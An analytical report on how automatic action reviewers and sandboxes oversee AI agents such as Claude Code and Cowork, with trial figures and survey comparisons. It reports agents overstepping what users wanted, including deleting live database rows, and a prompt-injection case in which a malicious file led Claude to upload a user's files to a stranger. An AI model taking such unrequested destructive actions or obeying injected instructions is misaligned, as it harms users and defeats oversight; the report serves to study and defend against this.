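If users approve nearly everything an agent asks to do, designers can stop relying on their approval. Automatic review replaces the user's decision, and a sandbox reduces how often the agent has to ask. Most of the published evidence on both comes from Anthropic and concerns developers using its own product, Claude Code.

### What runs, what the reviewer blocks and when a person decides

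Anthropic calls its version auto mode. The user's rules apply first, so actions she has forbidden stay blocked. The agent can then read files, and edit files in the project folder, without review. Most other actions, including shell commands and requests to outside services, go to the reviewer, as Anthropic explained in March 2026.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. In the March design, a quick yes-or-no check flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. The reviewer then reasoned longer about the flagged actions, which cut false alarms to 0.4%.

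By September, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* listed dozens of actions the reviewer blocks by default. Most concern software projects, but two would matter to Ruth, the piano teacher: permanently destroying files that existed before the session, and sending sensitive data to outsiders.

When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to permission prompts until the user approves an action. The user can also approve an action from the list of recently denied ones. In an automated run with nobody to ask, the agent skips the blocked action and carries on with the rest of the job.

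The reviewer also enforces limits that the user states in conversation, such as "wait until I review". But it rereads these limits from the conversation at each check, so one can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation, as Summer Yue's apparently was. Anthropic recommends that users who need a guarantee set a rule forbidding the action.

### From a preview to the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on 24 March as a preview for team subscribers. At the time, Anthropic recommended using it in isolated environments. All Claude Code users could turn it on from 10 July, and on 14 August it became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. Users who had already chosen another default kept it, though Claude Code might prompt them once about switching. By November, according to Anthropic, interactive sessions in the terminal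 and the VS Code editor started in auto mode on every plan.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, again for individual and team subscribers. This change matters more to people like Ruth because the apps include Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that can use her mail, calendar and files. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* explains how the three modes treat each connected tool.

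| Setting for the tool | Manual | Auto | Skip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always allow | Runs | Runs without review, unless marked as destructive | Runs |
| Needs approval | Asks the user | Runs unless the reviewer flags it | Runs |
| Always ask | Asks the user | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| Blocked | Doesn't run | Doesn't run | Doesn't run |

In Auto, actions set to "Needs approval" go to the reviewer instead of the user. In August, 9to5Google reported that Claude could now send Gmail messages and asked for approval by default. If that default corresponds to "Needs approval", an email can now go out without the user seeing it, unless the reviewer objects. To see every message before it is sent, Ruth would have to choose Manual or select "Always ask" in the mail connector's permissions, which was not yet available to everyone.

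Anthropic suggests that users consider Manual for tasks that involve money, important files or messages sent in their name. Much of a personal agent's work involves these, but new conversations on individual and team plans start in Auto unless the user has chosen Manual.

### The trial with 1,053 testers

The main evidence for the August change is a trial that Anthropic commissioned from a research vendor. The 1,053 paid testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, though the command never ran.

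The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automatic reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that the reviewer alone caught 800 and the testers alone caught 6. The rest of the table is calculated from these figures by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
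| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the reviewer and the tester to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only 6 more than the reviewer stopped alone. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5.2% of the 116 it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116. The commands that got past the reviewer seem to have been harder for people to recognise too, so a person clicking through prompts is probably a poor backup. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and one or two tricky ones could have produced this pattern.

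Testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic reviewer's stayed flat. This looks like habituation or tiredness. Some of the fall could also come from differences between testers, if those who reached 50 prompts had clicked quickly from the start.

The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so developers with their own files at risk would probably refuse more often. In the 2007 experiment with a bank's website, people using their own passwords stopped at the warning 36% more often than participants overall. A similar increase would raise the testers' refusal rate to only about 19%, so low stakes are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

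A bigger limitation is that the trial counted only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The case for the reviewer therefore also depends on its low rate of false alarms, which was measured on the work of Anthropic's own employees and may not hold elsewhere. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block, which Anthropic offers as evidence that the reviewer is useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, sessions of 26 harmless actions would produce the same figure through false alarms alone.

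### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, including only users who had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm rated at least 7 out of 10, such as deleting rows from a live company database, counted as serious. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

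These percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the systems also flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions and ten serious incidents. If the systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 auto sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally safe. That could happen if a blocked action made the systems more likely to flag a session. Anthropic doesn't give the numbers needed to rule this out. Auto mode was also still optional, so the people who chose it may have worked differently or on different tasks. The comparison adds some support to the trial, but I wouldn't put much weight on the ratio.

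An earlier test gives a better idea of what the reviewer misses. In March, Anthropic tried the reviewer on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The reviewer missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Ruth's lease would be difficult in the same way, because she did ask the agent to clean up the folder. Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. The company has since given the reviewer a newer model, so the miss rate has probably changed.

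It is harder to tell how much the reviewer helps against prompt injection. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode, so those models resisted nearly all the attacks without the reviewer. Automatic review helped OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex more, cutting the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI updated its reviewer shortly after the test.

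Willison, an outside observer, agreed that automatic review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He preferred to find a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

### Fewer prompts inside a sandbox

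A sandbox is one way to limit that access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced one for Claude Code that lets shell commands change files only in the working folder and connect only to approved servers. The user gets a prompt when a command tries to go further. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, apparently based on use inside the company.

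With the same reduction, the OpenClaw user who spent 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals would have spent three to five. Users might also read the remaining prompts more carefully, since these would be rarer and would concern actions outside the usual limits. Nobody seems to have tested whether people then refuse more of the dangerous actions.

The main drawback of sandboxes is the effort of setting them up. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* rates that effort as minimal on a Mac and low on Linux for the built-in sandbox, but high for a separate virtual machine. The built-in sandbox restricts only shell commands, not the agent's other tools, and on Windows it also requires a Linux system. These ratings assume that the user is a developer. Even for developers, Anthropic described sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance", because each new ability needs configuring.

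Cowork requires much less of its users. Anthropic argues that the degree of isolation should depend on how well the user can judge the agent's actions, and that people who don't program shouldn't have to assess shell commands. Cowork first ran in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Since October, new tasks on individual plans have run on Anthropic's servers. Ruth would therefore have nothing to configure, but the contents of any file the agent opened would go to those servers.

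Ruth would still decide which folders to connect. In May, Cowork could treat a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without deletion. The last option would suit her downloads, because the agent could sort them into folders but couldn't delete the lease.

### What a sandbox leaves exposed

A sandbox does little to protect accounts that the user has connected, such as Ruth's mail. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* says that isolation "doesn't limit what Claude reads or does" through the access she has granted. Similarly, a sandbox can allow or block a payment service, but it can't allow the ride to the airport that she wanted and block the lounge pass that she didn't.

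Even a sandbox that allows only a few approved services can let data leak out. Anthropic describes a case where a malicious file in a user's folder got Claude to upload other files to a stranger's account. The upload went to Anthropic's own service, which the sandbox had to allow for Cowork to work. Anthropic has since fixed that route, but every mail account provides a similar one because it is designed to send information to other people.

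Computer use, in which the agent clicks and types on the user's screen, does not run in a sandbox. Anthropic warns that the agent can then use any app the user has approved to change or delete files outside the connected folders. A person who lets the agent use her screen to avoid the trouble of setting up a connection may therefore lose protection she thinks she has.

Automatic review and sandboxes each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. A reviewer can check the recipient and content of an email that a sandbox would let through, and a sandbox still works when the reviewer mistakes a harmful action for something the user wanted. Neither does much to prevent a tactless email that is otherwise safe and correctly addressed.

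### Effort and protection compared

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviews 21 agent products and 59 papers available by April 2026. It compares the main ways of controlling an agent by how much effort each requires from the user and how much protection it gives.

| Way of controlling the agent | Products with it | User's effort | Protection |
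| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on folders, tools and networks | 16 of 21 | Moderate | Moderate |
| Approval of individual actions | 15 of 21 | High | High |
| Rules written in advance | 14 of 21 | High | Moderate to high |
| A model compares each action with the user's request | 0 of 21 | None | Less than high |

The team based the effort and protection ratings on judgement, not measurement, and the last rating follows from their conclusion that nothing yet combines low effort with high protection. Approval deserves its "high" protection rating only if people read the prompts. Wang and colleagues know that many don't, and in the tester trial approval protected people far less than automatic review did, although it took them much more effort.

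The count of zero is also already out of date. Claude Code's reviewer, which compares actions with what the user asked for, was in preview when the team finished counting and is now the default. That weakens one of the team's arguments for keeping people involved, that no product relies on a model alone to judge whether an action is safe. Claude Code still goes back to the user after the reviewer repeatedly blocks actions, but it lets most actions through without asking her.

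Wang and colleagues also argue, more convincingly, that some of the information needed for a decision isn't in the request and that a better model can't supply it. No reviewer can know that an old file is the only signed copy of Ruth's lease unless that information appears in the conversation. They suggest looking for such gaps before the job starts, while the user is still thinking about the task. At that point, "Is there anything in this folder you need to keep?" is much easier to answer than a later prompt about one file among two hundred.

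They also found that limits tend to widen and seldom shrink, because each "always allow" adds a permission and few products help users revoke it. OpenClaw was one of only two systems in which they found any way to narrow the limits, so it did better here than most commercial products.

### Previews, undo and activity logs

Products also offer ways to check the agent's work before or after a job, but there is hardly any evidence on how much harm these checks prevent.

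In Anthropic's older side panel for the Chrome browser, Manual mode begins with a plan listing the websites the agent will visit and the steps it will take. The user approves or changes the plan once. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, the newer panel starts in Auto mode and has no such plan. Users may miss the plan, since Claude Code users reject far more plans than permission prompts, and most of the students who tried OpenClaw wanted better previews.

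Skipping the user's approval is safer when an action can be undone, even if the user never sees the undo mechanism. Anthropic lets Claude Code edit project files without review partly because developers can inspect the changes in version control, which keeps earlier versions. Ruth has nothing like that for her downloads folder, so the same rule would protect her less. Cowork asks before permanently deleting a file, except during computer use, and Anthropic advises keeping backups and giving the agent its own folder. There is no comparable way to recover an email that has been sent. In every mode, the Chrome agent refuses some irreversible actions, including purchases and permanent deletions.

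Logs are useful for mistakes that the user can recognise and still correct. Cowork keeps a record of past runs of scheduled tasks, and Anthropic tells users to check the results after each one. Ruth could notice that the agent had moved a lesson to the wrong Thursday. She would be much less likely to notice data theft, which Anthropic points out would appear in the log only as a successful, authorised action. Reddit users who had such records were mostly pleased with them, but that is weak evidence of how often anyone reads them.

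### What a hobbyist's agent could adopt

A user who turns on OpenClaw's automatic review pays for the extra model calls, while Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code subscribers for such calls in August. She also can't assume that OpenClaw's reviewer catches 89% of dangerous commands, because that figure is for Anthropic's model and rules. The prompt injection results for Claude and Codex show how much two systems can differ. Anthropic's rules are mostly about code, and nobody seems to have tested whether any reviewer would catch a message to one family that reveals another family's fees.

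The sandbox would be harder to adopt. Anthropic has published the sandbox software as open source and notes that it can wrap other programs, so a skilled hobbyist could try running OpenClaw inside it. The sandbox blocks all network access until the user lists what to allow. That list is short for an agent that talks through WhatsApp and reads one calendar, but it could grow every day for an agent that browses the web, and the user may eventually allow everything. The software is also still a test version.

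Users often turn off safe settings that get in their way. The Cursor user who lost most of a project had turned off deletion protection to get a job done. Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were leading its engineers to bypass the checks altogether. Users will probably keep a default longer if they can make small exceptions to it, as Claude Code's list of denied actions allows. But the reviewer is designed never to approve a few kinds of action, such as sending private code or passwords to outsiders. A user who insists has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

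How long she stays out of auto mode depends on which interface she uses. In the terminal, switching modes affects only the current session, and the next one starts in auto mode unless she has changed the default. The newer Chrome panel keeps the last choice, according to Anthropic, so someone who picks "Skip all approvals" to get past one irritating block will still have no automatic checks the next day. Resetting the mode after each job would fix that but would require an extra click. Anthropic has not published how many people have left auto mode since August, or how many of them switched to Manual and how many to Skip.
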